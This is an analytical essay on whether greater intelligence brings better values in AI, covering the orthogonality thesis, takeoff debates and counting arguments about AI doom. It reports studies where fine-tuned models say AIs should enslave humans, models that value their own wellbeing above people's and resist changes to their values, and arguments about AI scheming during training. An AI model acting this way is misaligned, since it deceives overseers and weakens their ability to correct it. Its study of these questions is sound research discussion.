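Philosophers argued about whether greater intelligence brings better values long before anyone thought of a Power. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers contrasts the traditional views of David Hume and Immanuel Kant because they imply different things about what happens to a machine's values as it becomes more intelligent.

Hume held that people use reason to learn what is true and how to get what they want, but that their goals come from their desires. He wrote in the 1730s that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. On this view, greater intelligence improves a mind's values only by correcting its factual mistakes.

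That improvement can still be large. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined a planet where the Dexters and the Sinisters fight bitterly over which side of the road people should drive on. Both parties regard the question as a moral one, but each holds its position because it wants fewer accidents and believes its own side of the road is safer. A clever mind could therefore settle the dispute with accident figures. Many human disputes are partly like this. However, the figures help only because both parties want fewer accidents. Someone who wanted more could use the same figures to choose the more dangerous side.

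Kant thought that reason sets limits on what people may want. It requires them to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money on a promise he means to break can't will that everyone do the same, because then nobody would believe such promises and he couldn't borrow. Kant also held that reason forbids treating any rational being merely as a means. If he was right, a fully rational Power could not use people as raw material, because humans are rational beings too, even if they think more slowly. This would be more reassuring than Yudkowsky's 1998 argument, under which the greatest good might have required using everyone's atoms.

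A Power might be superb at planning without being rational in Kant's sense. Some modern Kantians try to rule this out by arguing that anyone who acts at all is already committed to moral principles. In a 2006 paper called "Agency, Shmagency", the philosopher David Enoch replied by imagining a being without that commitment. The being accepts that it may not count as an agent and is happy to be a "shmagent", which plans and does things much as agents do. Kantians may be right to call this being irrational or confused, but that would not stop it from dismantling the Earth.

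Moral realists disagree about whether knowing a moral truth moves a person to act. Internalists think it does. On the simplest version of this view, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to help has at least some motive to help. The young Yudkowsky needed a stronger version, in which that motive outweighs all others. Externalists such as David Brink think a person could know what is right and not care. On their view, a Power could understand morality better than any human philosopher and still commit mass murder.

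Psychopaths look like evidence for externalism. In 2010 the psychologists Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. The three groups judged the dilemmas in much the same way, and the researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Internalists have long replied that such people don't really judge an act wrong, and only report that others call it wrong.

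That reply may save internalism, but it creates a problem for the optimist. If moral knowledge requires caring, a mind could be brilliant at physics, strategy and predicting what people will say about ethics, and still lack moral knowledge because it doesn't care. Intelligence alone would not be enough to find the moral truth. The optimist needs intelligence to lead to moral knowledge and moral knowledge to lead to good action, and a definition of moral knowledge that secures one of these steps tends to weaken the other.

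Bostrom used a similar point to argue that his thesis survives even if Hume was wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and Bostrom could agree. The man might still be extremely good at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays, and the thesis is only about that kind of intelligence.

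### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon see a flaw in this narrow use of "intelligence". In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, published online in 2021, they set out what they call the standard argument for the danger. Its premises are that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first premise relies on general intelligence, the broad human ability that includes thinking about one's goals and revising them. The second relies on instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at achieving existing goals. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

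Bostrom's own words partly support the charge. His 1997 definition of a superintelligence included general wisdom, and a being that covers the universe with park benches seems to lack some of that wisdom. By 2012 he was using a definition of intelligence that leaves wisdom out, so a reader who combines the two texts may think he has shown more than he has.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon that the argument still holds. A machine can be fully able to think about its goal and decide to keep it anyway, because its present goal is the standard by which it judges the alternatives. Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection supplies a different standard, which is Kant's claim in different words.

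One can also make the whole argument using the narrow meaning of "intelligence". To escape human control, a machine would need to predict people, persuade them, find weaknesses in computer systems and invent things. None of these skills obviously requires the ability to act for moral reasons. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly. They deny only that superintelligence would be the cause, a disagreement that is mostly about terminology and would make little difference to the people harmed.

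### A model trained on bad code

Researchers can now change a capable AI's training and see how this affects the values it expresses. *Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment of this kind. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. None of the examples mentioned ethics.

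They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave a misaligned answer about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans or giving users dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did this. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. In *Nature* in January 2026, they reported a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 on the selected questions.

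In one control, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user said it was for a computer security class. That copy stayed well behaved, so the code by itself didn't cause the change. The first copy seems to have learned to act like someone who would secretly sabotage a customer's program, and such a person probably has other bad qualities.

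Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the result in June 2025 by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in three families of models, including one model with only half a billion parameters. In the same month, a team at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a "toxic persona" and largely controls the effect. The team also reversed the effect by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

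This modestly supports the orthogonality thesis. A short course of training turned a polite model into a nasty one without making it much more or less capable, and another short course turned it back. If intelligence alone held a model's values in place, these changes should have been harder to make. However, the experiment didn't test whether a far more intelligent system would resist them.

The results also give optimists some support. The model's good qualities came and went together, whereas the strong form of the thesis might lead one to expect a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he hadn't predicted this result and that it was possibly "the best AI news of 2025 so far", because it suggested that training had tangled all the good things together. If so, engineers may not have to specify every part of human decency separately.

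But the models probably learned this connection between traits by learning to predict human writing, in which people who sabotage their customers tend to be unpleasant in other ways. A Power that had learned mainly from its own experiments might not have the connection. Even one that started with it might treat it as a habit of human authors and drop it while redesigning itself. No model in these studies was redesigning itself, so the studies offer no evidence on whether a Power would do so.

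### Do preferences become more consistent?

Bostrom's bench-maker has a single stable ranking of outcomes, but Roko had objected that real minds may not have one. Another reader on Overcoming Bias made the objection more precise. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea can't be maximising anything, because no set of scores for the three drinks fits those choices.

Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested AI models for such inconsistencies in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer. They put each pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. Then they fitted a standard statistical model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a spread σ<sub>x</sub>, and the probability of choosing x over y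 is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x scores 2.0, y scores 0.6 and both have a spread of 1, the AI should choose x about 84% of the time. If its answers fit such scores well across many pairs, it is behaving as though it had a consistent ranking.

The fit improved as models did better on a general knowledge exam, and circular preferences became rarer. An AI answering at random would give circular answers for a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular. The largest models gave circular answers for less than 1% of groups.

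Preferences can be consistent without being good. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o appeared to value lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Probably nobody at OpenAI chose these values. More capable models were also less willing to accept future changes to their values, which fits the story about Gandhi. If the findings are sound, greater ability made the models' preferences more consistent but didn't give them the values their makers wanted.

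There are good reasons to doubt some of these results. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued later in 2025 that such results depend heavily on how researchers word the question. When they let GPT-4o express no preference between lives in different countries, most of the apparent inequality disappeared. Someone forced to choose between two strangers' lives a thousand times may show a slight but regular bias, which a statistical model will convert into an exchange rate. But the bias may not guide what the person does when nobody forces a choice.

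In October 2025, a pseudonymous blogger, Arctotherium, applied the same forced-choice method to newer models. Most again weighted some groups of people much more heavily than others, though xAI's Grok 4 Fast weighted everyone almost equally. The pattern therefore isn't limited to GPT-4o, but repeating the method can't answer an objection to the method itself.

The trend with size is also hard to interpret because companies usually give their most capable models the most additional training, and that training, rather than intelligence, may have made the preferences more orderly. Answering a questionnaire also differs from working on a long project, where Hägele and colleagues found that AI models' mistakes become more erratic the longer the models work.

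Even a perfect version of this study would not settle the disagreement about a Power. Mazeika and colleagues compared models built by similar methods from similar text, all within or near the human range of ability. Yudkowsky's 1998 claim was about a mind so far beyond that range that it would see moral truths no human had found. An optimist who shares this view can say that the models aren't intelligent enough yet, and no experiment on a weaker mind can prove him wrong. But he would then need some other reason to expect better values to appear at higher intelligence. When Yudkowsky looked for one, he concluded that he had only assumed they would.

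## How far did the disagreement turn on how a Power would arise?

Yudkowsky changed his mind about a Power's values but not about how one would arise. He still expected people to build a machine that would improve itself very quickly and leave everyone else behind. Many of the people he argued with in 1998 disagreed with him and Vinge partly because they were forecasting a different event. Hanson imagined huge numbers of copied human minds competing for work, and More imagined superintelligences finding a place in a busy economy.

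### Hours or decades

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) suggested that a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might never agree on when it began or ended. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky estimated that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after the right kind of AI.

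Vinge expected change to come quickly because machines could try things out in simulation much faster than brains can. Hanson replied on 7 September 1998 that most thoughtful people would accept strange superhuman minds as a possibility over the next billion years. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected such minds within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson took him to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that human progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

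Finney suggested that computers might make little difference until their total power rivalled that of all human brains. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double only every two years. That growth rate would astonish an economist, but it is much slower than the takeoff Vinge described.

For a faster takeoff, machines have to speed up their own improvement. Yudkowsky had illustrated this with a group of computers, each as capable as a human researcher, that takes two years to double the speed of computers. The group then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

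2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the speed would be infinite, though physical limits would stop the process earlier. Hanson called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it only to illustrate feedback, and that the scenario wasn't plausible.

The calculation works only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought. In his symposium commentary, Hanson argued that improvements get harder as the easy ones run out. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so later years of schooling add less. For decades, better computers had made engineers more capable, but chips kept improving at about the same rate because the design work got harder too.

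Suppose each doubling takes h times as much thought as the one before. The nth doubling then takes

2 × (h/2)<sup>n−1</sup> years.

If h is 1, the result is Yudkowsky's series. If h is 1.5, the doublings still get shorter and add up to eight years. If h is 2, every doubling takes two years, and above 2, progress slows down. Hanson's argument therefore requires the work to get harder at least as fast as the machines get better.

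Hanson asked the list for figures on chip research. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provided some. It found that doubling the density of a chip now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that is roughly 15% more researchers each time, which would make h about 1.15. This estimate is too low, because the later researchers also had much better computers, so it counts against Hanson less than it seems to.

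It also assumes that research requires only thought. More argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved. He therefore expected a Surge, in which change speeds up but stays continuous. Borrowing a term from physics, Benford similarly said that a "resistive term" such as glitches or power failures can keep any singularity from becoming infinite.

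If a tenth of the original two-year doubling time is spent on work that faster thinking can't shorten, each doubling takes at least about ten weeks. Computers could still become about 32 times faster every year. If half the time is spent on such work, each doubling takes at least a year. More's argument is strong against a 100-hour takeoff, but his gentler Surge requires physical processes to limit the speed of a large share of the work.

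Hanson himself at first expected change to come slowly. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) estimated from economic history that a much faster kind of growth might begin in about another century and a half. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, quoted his conclusion that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even technologies as widely useful as the computer, and wondered about it in light of a newer essay. By 2008, Hanson was writing in *IEEE Spectrum* that intelligent machines might shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. He had moved closer to Vinge on speed, but he still expected the whole economy to grow together.

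A soft takeoff would make forecasting easier, because people could study each generation of minds before the next arrived. In a hard takeoff, they would have to make all their forecasts beforehand. A soft takeoff would also give people time to notice a bad goal and correct it, though it wouldn't make a mind any kinder. In his reply to More, Vinge wrote that a soft takeoff "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one".

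Even a soft takeoff might end in a mind as strange as any Vinge feared. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a forum post about Charles Stross's novel, criticizes many people who expect a slow takeoff for imagining only its early part, which humans can still understand. More's commentary has this limitation, since it describes only superintelligences entering today's economy.

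### One Power or many

The speed of a takeoff also affects how many Powers there would be. A group six months ahead of its rivals would finish a 100-hour takeoff before any of them started, but would be only a twentieth of the way through a ten-year takeoff when they began.

Two groups might also start a hard takeoff at almost the same time. Vinge imagined two states with secret military programmes, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently. They would spy on each other with better and better technology and take enormous risks in the final hours. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

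If one Power dominates, everything depends on its values, as in Bostrom's track hypothesis. If many compete, a forecaster can ask which kinds will survive and multiply. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, did this for uploads, which are human minds copied from brains into computers:

1. Copying an upload is quick and cheap.
2. The uploads most willing to copy themselves, even for a hard or short life, soon outnumber the rest.
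3. They all need work, so wages fall.

In *overpopulation*, a 1998 list post, Hanson added that wages would fall to subsistence whatever hardware the uploads ran on. Better hardware would change only their initial number, their size and perhaps their speed. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he reached a related result for machines in general. At first they make human workers more productive and raise their wages, but eventually they can replace the workers and wages can fall.

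Hanson used similar reasoning about space. *The Economics of Science Fiction*, one of his web pages, describes a model in which the colonists at the frontier are those whose habits got them there first. The model needs only this and a few weak assumptions about technology to predict how long the colonists stay at each stop and how fast their ships fly, so nobody needs to know what they think about.

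These forecasts are a good answer to the claim that superhuman minds are completely unpredictable, but they depend on continued competition. A single Power, or several that agreed to limit copying, could keep values that competition would otherwise eliminate.

Kindness is one such value. Suppose that selfish Powers grow by 10% a year, while Powers that give some of their resources to humans grow by 9%. If the two kinds start with equal resources, the kinder ones will hold about 29% of the total after a century and about 1% after five centuries. A single Power has no rival to outgrow it, so it could stay generous or cruel forever.

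Chislenko preferred many minds but wanted limits on their competition. His ideal was a free-market "Society of Mind" with safeguards against coercion, and he feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg". He therefore called for research on contracts, game theory and secure communication. Such research would make life among Powers safer for those able to enforce a contract, a group that might not include humans.

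Sandberg guessed that a group would need at least the population of a small nation to keep developing technology by itself, because progress requires so many specialists. That is a fair reason to doubt that a company or a lone inventor could leave everyone else behind, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could, since a machine that learned each specialism might run a million copies of itself.

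### Built, amplified, copied or connected

On 15 September 1998 Vinge ranked the scenarios from most to least likely, in a list that Hanson forwarded the next day:

1. a very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution, in which many small processors share the work
2. no Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software
3. intelligence amplification, tied with
4. Metaman, the gradual merger of people and machines into a global organism.

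He left fifth place open and gave no probabilities, so the gaps between the places could be large or small.

Vinge explained the second scenario with "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a rule he made up but did not claim was true. Under this rule, the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each thousandfold increase in power would add the same amount of usefulness.

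A mind's origin is some guide to its motives. Engineers building one from scratch might give it almost any goal, while an amplified human would start with human goals. In his 1993 essay, Vinge thought amplification was probably the easier route, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match with computer assistance in 1998, and for some years such teams could beat computers playing alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little. Amplification may also be a brief stage in other fields, though few of them are as well defined as chess.

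In 2005 Vinge recommended amplification as a way to try for a soft takeoff, since it might help researchers keep up with events. His friend Mike Gannis raised the familiar objection about humans' evolved aggression, and joked that he would trust only himself to become a god first. Vinge took the danger seriously and proposed encouraging public research and spreading its benefits as widely as possible, because he thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any one person and technology could draw on that wisdom.

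An upload might be the easiest superhuman mind to predict, at least at first, because people would have known the original. Vinge added that uploading avoids most arguments that an artificial mind is impossible. But he thought that speeding up an upload without changing anything else would make it only weakly superhuman. An upload's kindness would depend on whose brain was copied, and later on which copies multiplied.

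A mind that grew out of a network might have no maker whose values it could inherit. In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge suggested that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature. They could still learn to predict its behaviour, but they would be unlikely to ask whether it was benevolent.

A designed machine could arrive gradually or suddenly. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec compared the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates. He thought robots might match the senses and movement of reptiles within a decade and learn like mammals sometime in the next half century. Yudkowsky's AI was also designed, but he thought it could go from less than human to superintelligent in a fraction of a second.

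| Writer | Event imagined | Could people predict it? | Would it be kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1998) | Very hard takeoff across many small processors | Much less than past progress | Unclear, and a soft takeoff would be safer |
| Yudkowsky (1998) | One AI that rapidly rewrites itself | Not its thoughts | It would do good, perhaps without sparing people |
| Bostrom (1998) | Superintelligence, probably without rivals | Often, from its makers' values | As kind as its makers intend |
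| Hanson (1994) | Many competing uploads | In outline, from economics and selection | Selection decides, and wages fall |
| More (1998) | Superintelligences within a human economy | Change would be continuous | No forecast, but they would need others' cooperation |
| Moravec (1999) | Robot industries competing in markets | In outline, from economics | Indifferent, so people need legal protection |

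The writers' different expectations about how a Power would arise explain much of their disagreement about prediction. Hanson and Moravec could use economics because they expected many competitors, and More expected change slow enough to follow. But these differences don't explain why Bostrom disagreed with Vinge. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could quickly develop nanotechnology, and he took seriously the possibility of the Earth becoming a giant computer in a few days. He still thought people could predict a good deal about a superintelligence from its values.

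Scenarios explain less of the disagreement about kindness, since Yudkowsky reversed his forecast while still imagining much the same machine.

### Vinge's concept and Earth's Singularity

Some of the disagreement was about words. On 16 September 1998 Hanson admitted he had wrongly assumed that Vinge had a specific enough concept in mind to focus the debate. Vinge wouldn't defend his views on timing, so Hanson compared him to Drexler. As far as Hanson knew, Drexler had expressed dramatic opinions in private about when nanotechnology would arrive but had never defended them in public.

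Yudkowsky had already agreed with part of this complaint. On 11 September he told Hanson that Vinge's idea was correct but "too abstract to be analyzed for correctness or flaws", and that people had to add a specific model before they could argue about it. He listed six subjects the argument should cover: progress in computing, the growth of self-improving AI, the technology invented by enhanced minds, the technology for enhancing brains, the cognitive science of the results, and society's response.

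The list was a sensible way to investigate whether a Power might arise and how fast, but none of its six items covered a Power's values, which mattered most to anyone who hoped to live alongside one. Yudkowsky thought people could learn about life after the Singularity only by going through it, and wrote that he didn't ultimately care.

Later that day Yudkowsky told Hanson that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it. Hanson was asking about a concept in Vinge's mind, while Yudkowsky was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", a real event that no definition could change. Yudkowsky was right that unclear writing by Vinge wouldn't stop a machine from becoming superintelligent, but people can't test a forecast without knowing which event would count. He conceded that if the Singularity came through enhanced brains, his description of an AI would be irrelevant.

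A week later Hanson asked whether the people who believed in a "strong singularity" meant the same thing by it. The same day Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to each man in the language of his profession. The mathematician Vinge sees models break down, the economist Hanson sees a rapid but knowable revolution, and Yudkowsky sees intelligence tear down the foundations of the world. The parody is a fair description of the symposium and suggests that at least some of the differences in the table came from the writers' training.

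Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed the argument in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts. This time they concentrated on whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a much clearer question than whether there would be a Singularity.

AI development up to 2026 looks more like a soft takeoff with many competitors than like Vinge's first choice. It has taken years, and several companies have built advanced models. Hägele and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba. These companies run their largest models in big data centres, not on a network of small processors scattered through the world. None of the models is an upload or an amplified person, though they all learned from human writing.

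Vinge's second choice, Murphy's Counterpoint, in which software complexity stops progress, looks less likely by a test he proposed in 1998. He wrote that he would bet on it if people kept designing software by deterministic methods, but that the Singularity was probably coming if they turned to less predictable methods resembling biology. Engineers now train neural networks instead of writing out their rules, which is close to the less predictable methods he described.

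The slow pace so far is only weak evidence against a hard takeoff, because Vinge's takeoff begins when machines reach human level, and he thought the takeoff might come without obvious warning. Companies already use AI models to help write the software for new models. If people remain the slowest part of that process, removing them from it could make it much faster.

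## Can anyone call a Power unpredictable and still be confident of its values?

At the 1998 symposium, Yudkowsky wrote in a single sentence that he couldn't model the Singularity and that he was "sure enough" that its probable moral value vastly outweighed humanity's.

A person can consistently call a Power unpredictable and still argue about whether it will be kind, if he means only that people can't foresee its methods. But if he means that they can't foresee its values either, he has no grounds for calling it benevolent or hostile.

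### The exception Yudkowsky made

In 1998 Yudkowsky applied a strict test to other people's forecasts of life after the Singularity. He thought they carried over assumptions from their own world, based on evolution, everyday physics or game theory among mortals. None of these would survive, he wrote, so an argument about that life counts only if someone could program it into an AI that starts as a blank slate. His own answer to what life would be like afterwards was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

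But he said he could program one answer elegantly, that the Singularity is good. He had deliberately excluded values from what he claimed not to know, because he thought any sufficiently clever mind could work out what is good by logic. This is consistent, but his confidence depends on a premise he acknowledged assuming, that moral questions have true answers. It also depends on his claim that superintelligent minds would be more likely to be influenced by those answers, which is a forecast about life after the Singularity.

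*The Singularitarian Principles* still contains this tension. In it, Yudkowsky asked whether a dog could have understood an ape, or Socrates could have predicted the 1800s, and what makes people think they have the Singularity right. He also wrote that a superintelligent mind would probably be super-ethical. If a long record of failed foresight is a reason to doubt other forecasts, it is also a reason to doubt this one.

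### The two schools of 2007

By 2007, Yudkowsky was annoyed that people conflated several ideas under the word "Singularity". *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) separates them into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Advocates he named | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event Horizon | Vinge | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind. | Only a mind at least as smart could know what they will do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable. |
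| Intelligence Explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. | This feedback runs away and rapidly produces superintelligence. |

His third school, Accelerating Change, includes Kurzweil and holds that technology follows curves smooth enough to date inventions in advance.

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support each other while the strong claims tend to conflict. He gave the example of someone who predicts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, and so contradicts both of the other schools. He didn't explain how the strong claims in the table conflict, but runaway feedback requires superhuman minds to keep improving themselves, so anyone who expects it has predicted something those minds will do.

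He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers k further improvements on average. If k is 0.98, a single improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 improvements, and then the process stops. If k is 1.02, only physical limits will stop it. A forecaster who is sure that k is above 1 claims to know something fairly precise about minds that the Event Horizon school considers unknowable.

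None of the claims in the table is about values. This is an improvement on 1998, when Yudkowsky presented the Singularity's speed, strangeness and goodness together. Members of either school can expect a Power to be kind or deadly, but they need a separate argument for that.

### Bostrom on steering

Bostrom had raised a practical objection to the strong Event Horizon claim at the symposium. He pointed out that, if the claim is true, people know little about the world after the Singularity and can't find out more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to bring about a good Singularity, since he couldn't tell how anything he did now would affect it.

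Bostrom was right about total unpredictability, but steering requires very little foresight. Suppose an engineer thinks a careful design has a 31% chance of producing a kind Power and a careless one has a 30% chance. She has a reason to be careful, even though she expects to fail either way. Vinge wanted a soft takeoff because he thought it would be safer, so he never gave up this much foresight. Bostrom's objection therefore refutes the most extreme version of Vinge's claim, but not his usual position.

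It also doesn't show that a sceptic should be indifferent to whether anyone builds a Power. If a stranger offers a woman a sealed box in exchange for her house, she would be sensible to refuse even though she doesn't know what the box contains.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Pessimists can avoid the self-undermining problem. They can agree that nobody knows what a Power will want, and argue from this that it will probably kill everyone.

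Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the introduction to their 2025 book that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not, in a passage that Quirk quotes with approval in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* A person who buys one lottery ticket can be nearly certain that it won't win without knowing which numbers will be drawn. An ice cube dropped into hot water will certainly have melted ten minutes later, though nobody can calculate where each molecule will be. Yudkowsky and Soares call predictions like these easy calls, and predictions of the details hard calls. They think a superintelligence's exact wants are a hard call and human extinction is an easy one.

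Under Vingean uncertainty, a forecaster infers the result from a goal he knows. Here he is confident of the result without knowing the goal, because so many goals would lead to it.

The reasoning works for lotteries because people know how the numbers are drawn. A lottery that draws six numbers from 59 has 45,057,474 possible draws, and its operators take care to make them equally likely. For ice, people have a good theory of heat and a great deal of experience. They have neither a good theory of the goals of superintelligent minds nor much experience with them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could refute.

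Quirk thought the comparison with physics suggested a certainty close to that of a natural law. The easy calls he found in the book were a mixed collection, including the predictions that the chess program Stockfish will beat the reader and that artificial minds will exceed human ones. He agreed that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but was less persuaded that it would decide to. One easy call on the list failed. In 1972 almost anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane broke up about ten kilometres above the ground, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares cite her as a ray of hope.

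Yudkowsky himself had set a demanding standard for such predictions. He wrote in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* that some conclusions about the future do seem forced, but that these should be relatively rare because the future is hard to predict. *Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts the book's thesis with "probably" added before "dies", which weakens the claim considerably.

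### The counting argument

To show that extinction is an easy call, a pessimist can count goals:

1. A superintelligence could have any of an enormous number of goals.
2. Only a tiny fraction of those goals would leave humans alive if a superintelligence pursued them.
3. Nothing in the way people build it strongly favours that fraction.
4. It will therefore probably have one of the other goals, and everyone will die.

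The orthogonality thesis supports the claim that many goals are possible, and instrumental convergence the claim that most of them are deadly. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think almost no drives would always be compatible with human flourishing.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their book's website that training an AI to behave well doesn't show what it values. Their example is an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may care about red barns, or it may like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. All of these motives produce a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the AI is much smarter and has more options.

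Yudkowsky and Soares's usual precedent is evolution, which "trained" humans to spread their genes. In an online poll, they asked people to imagine a superbeing offering, for one dollar, to have a million children born next year, each with one of the respondent's chromosomes. Since a person has 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, and some people may have distrusted the superbeing.

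### An argument that proves too much

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacked a narrower argument of this kind about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer, because many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour.

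Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that AIs can't learn arithmetic. They took the case of a neural network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of rules that fit all the examples is therefore

19,999<sup>100,000,000 − 992</sup>

and only one of these gives the right answer to every other problem. The share of them that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. If training picked a rule at random, the network would have had no real chance of learning to add, but it did learn.

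Real networks can learn the bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that did almost perfectly on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks were usually close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training somehow avoids them.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give them all the same probability. But the resulting probabilities depend on how she divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and someone draws a straight line at random from one point of the circle to another. How likely is this line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

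- If someone picks the two end points at random, the answer is 1/3. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other must land on the third of the circle between the two remaining corners.
- If she picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2, because the point must lie in the inner half of the radius.
- If she picks a random point inside the circle as the middle of the line, the answer is 1/4, because the point must lie in a smaller circle with a quarter of the area.

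All three methods are random, and nothing in the question favours any one of them. In the same way, a forecaster could count the goals a philosopher can describe, the possible settings of a neural network, or the training runs real companies might carry out. Friendly minds may be very rare in one count and fairly common in another.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal separate from its behaviour. They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies, which may be aiming at flies or at small black dots. Evolution couldn't select for one over the other, because most small black dots in a frog's world are flies. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope see no problem, since the frog gets fed either way. They put the chance of scheming arising by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

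The frog is a risky example for an optimist, because a frog that snaps at black dots will go hungry in a room full of drifting soot. A Power might change the world far more than soot changes that room. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a situation where an AI's habits stop producing the results its makers wanted.

### Replies to the critics

Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that the arithmetic example counts the wrong things. Training sets the numbers in a network, and many more settings produce simple rules than complicated ones. Someone who counts settings should therefore expect the network to learn addition, and could still expect it to have an unfriendly goal.

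One commenter distinguished sums from goals. Training removes a wrong rule for addition because the rule produces wrong answers. But an AI with almost any goal has a reason to behave well during training if it is clever enough to see that this will help it later, so good behaviour would rule out hardly any goals. This answers the arithmetic example, but only for an AI that already understands its situation and can keep up a long deception. The commenter accepted that counting is negligible evidence about AIs that can't do this.

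Another participant asked why the number of possibilities still matters once some are much more probable than others. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but a person can be about 95% sure that it lands heads between 57% and 63% of the time. The participant also mentioned a 2023 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The AI learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. The researchers corrected this by placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of the training games.

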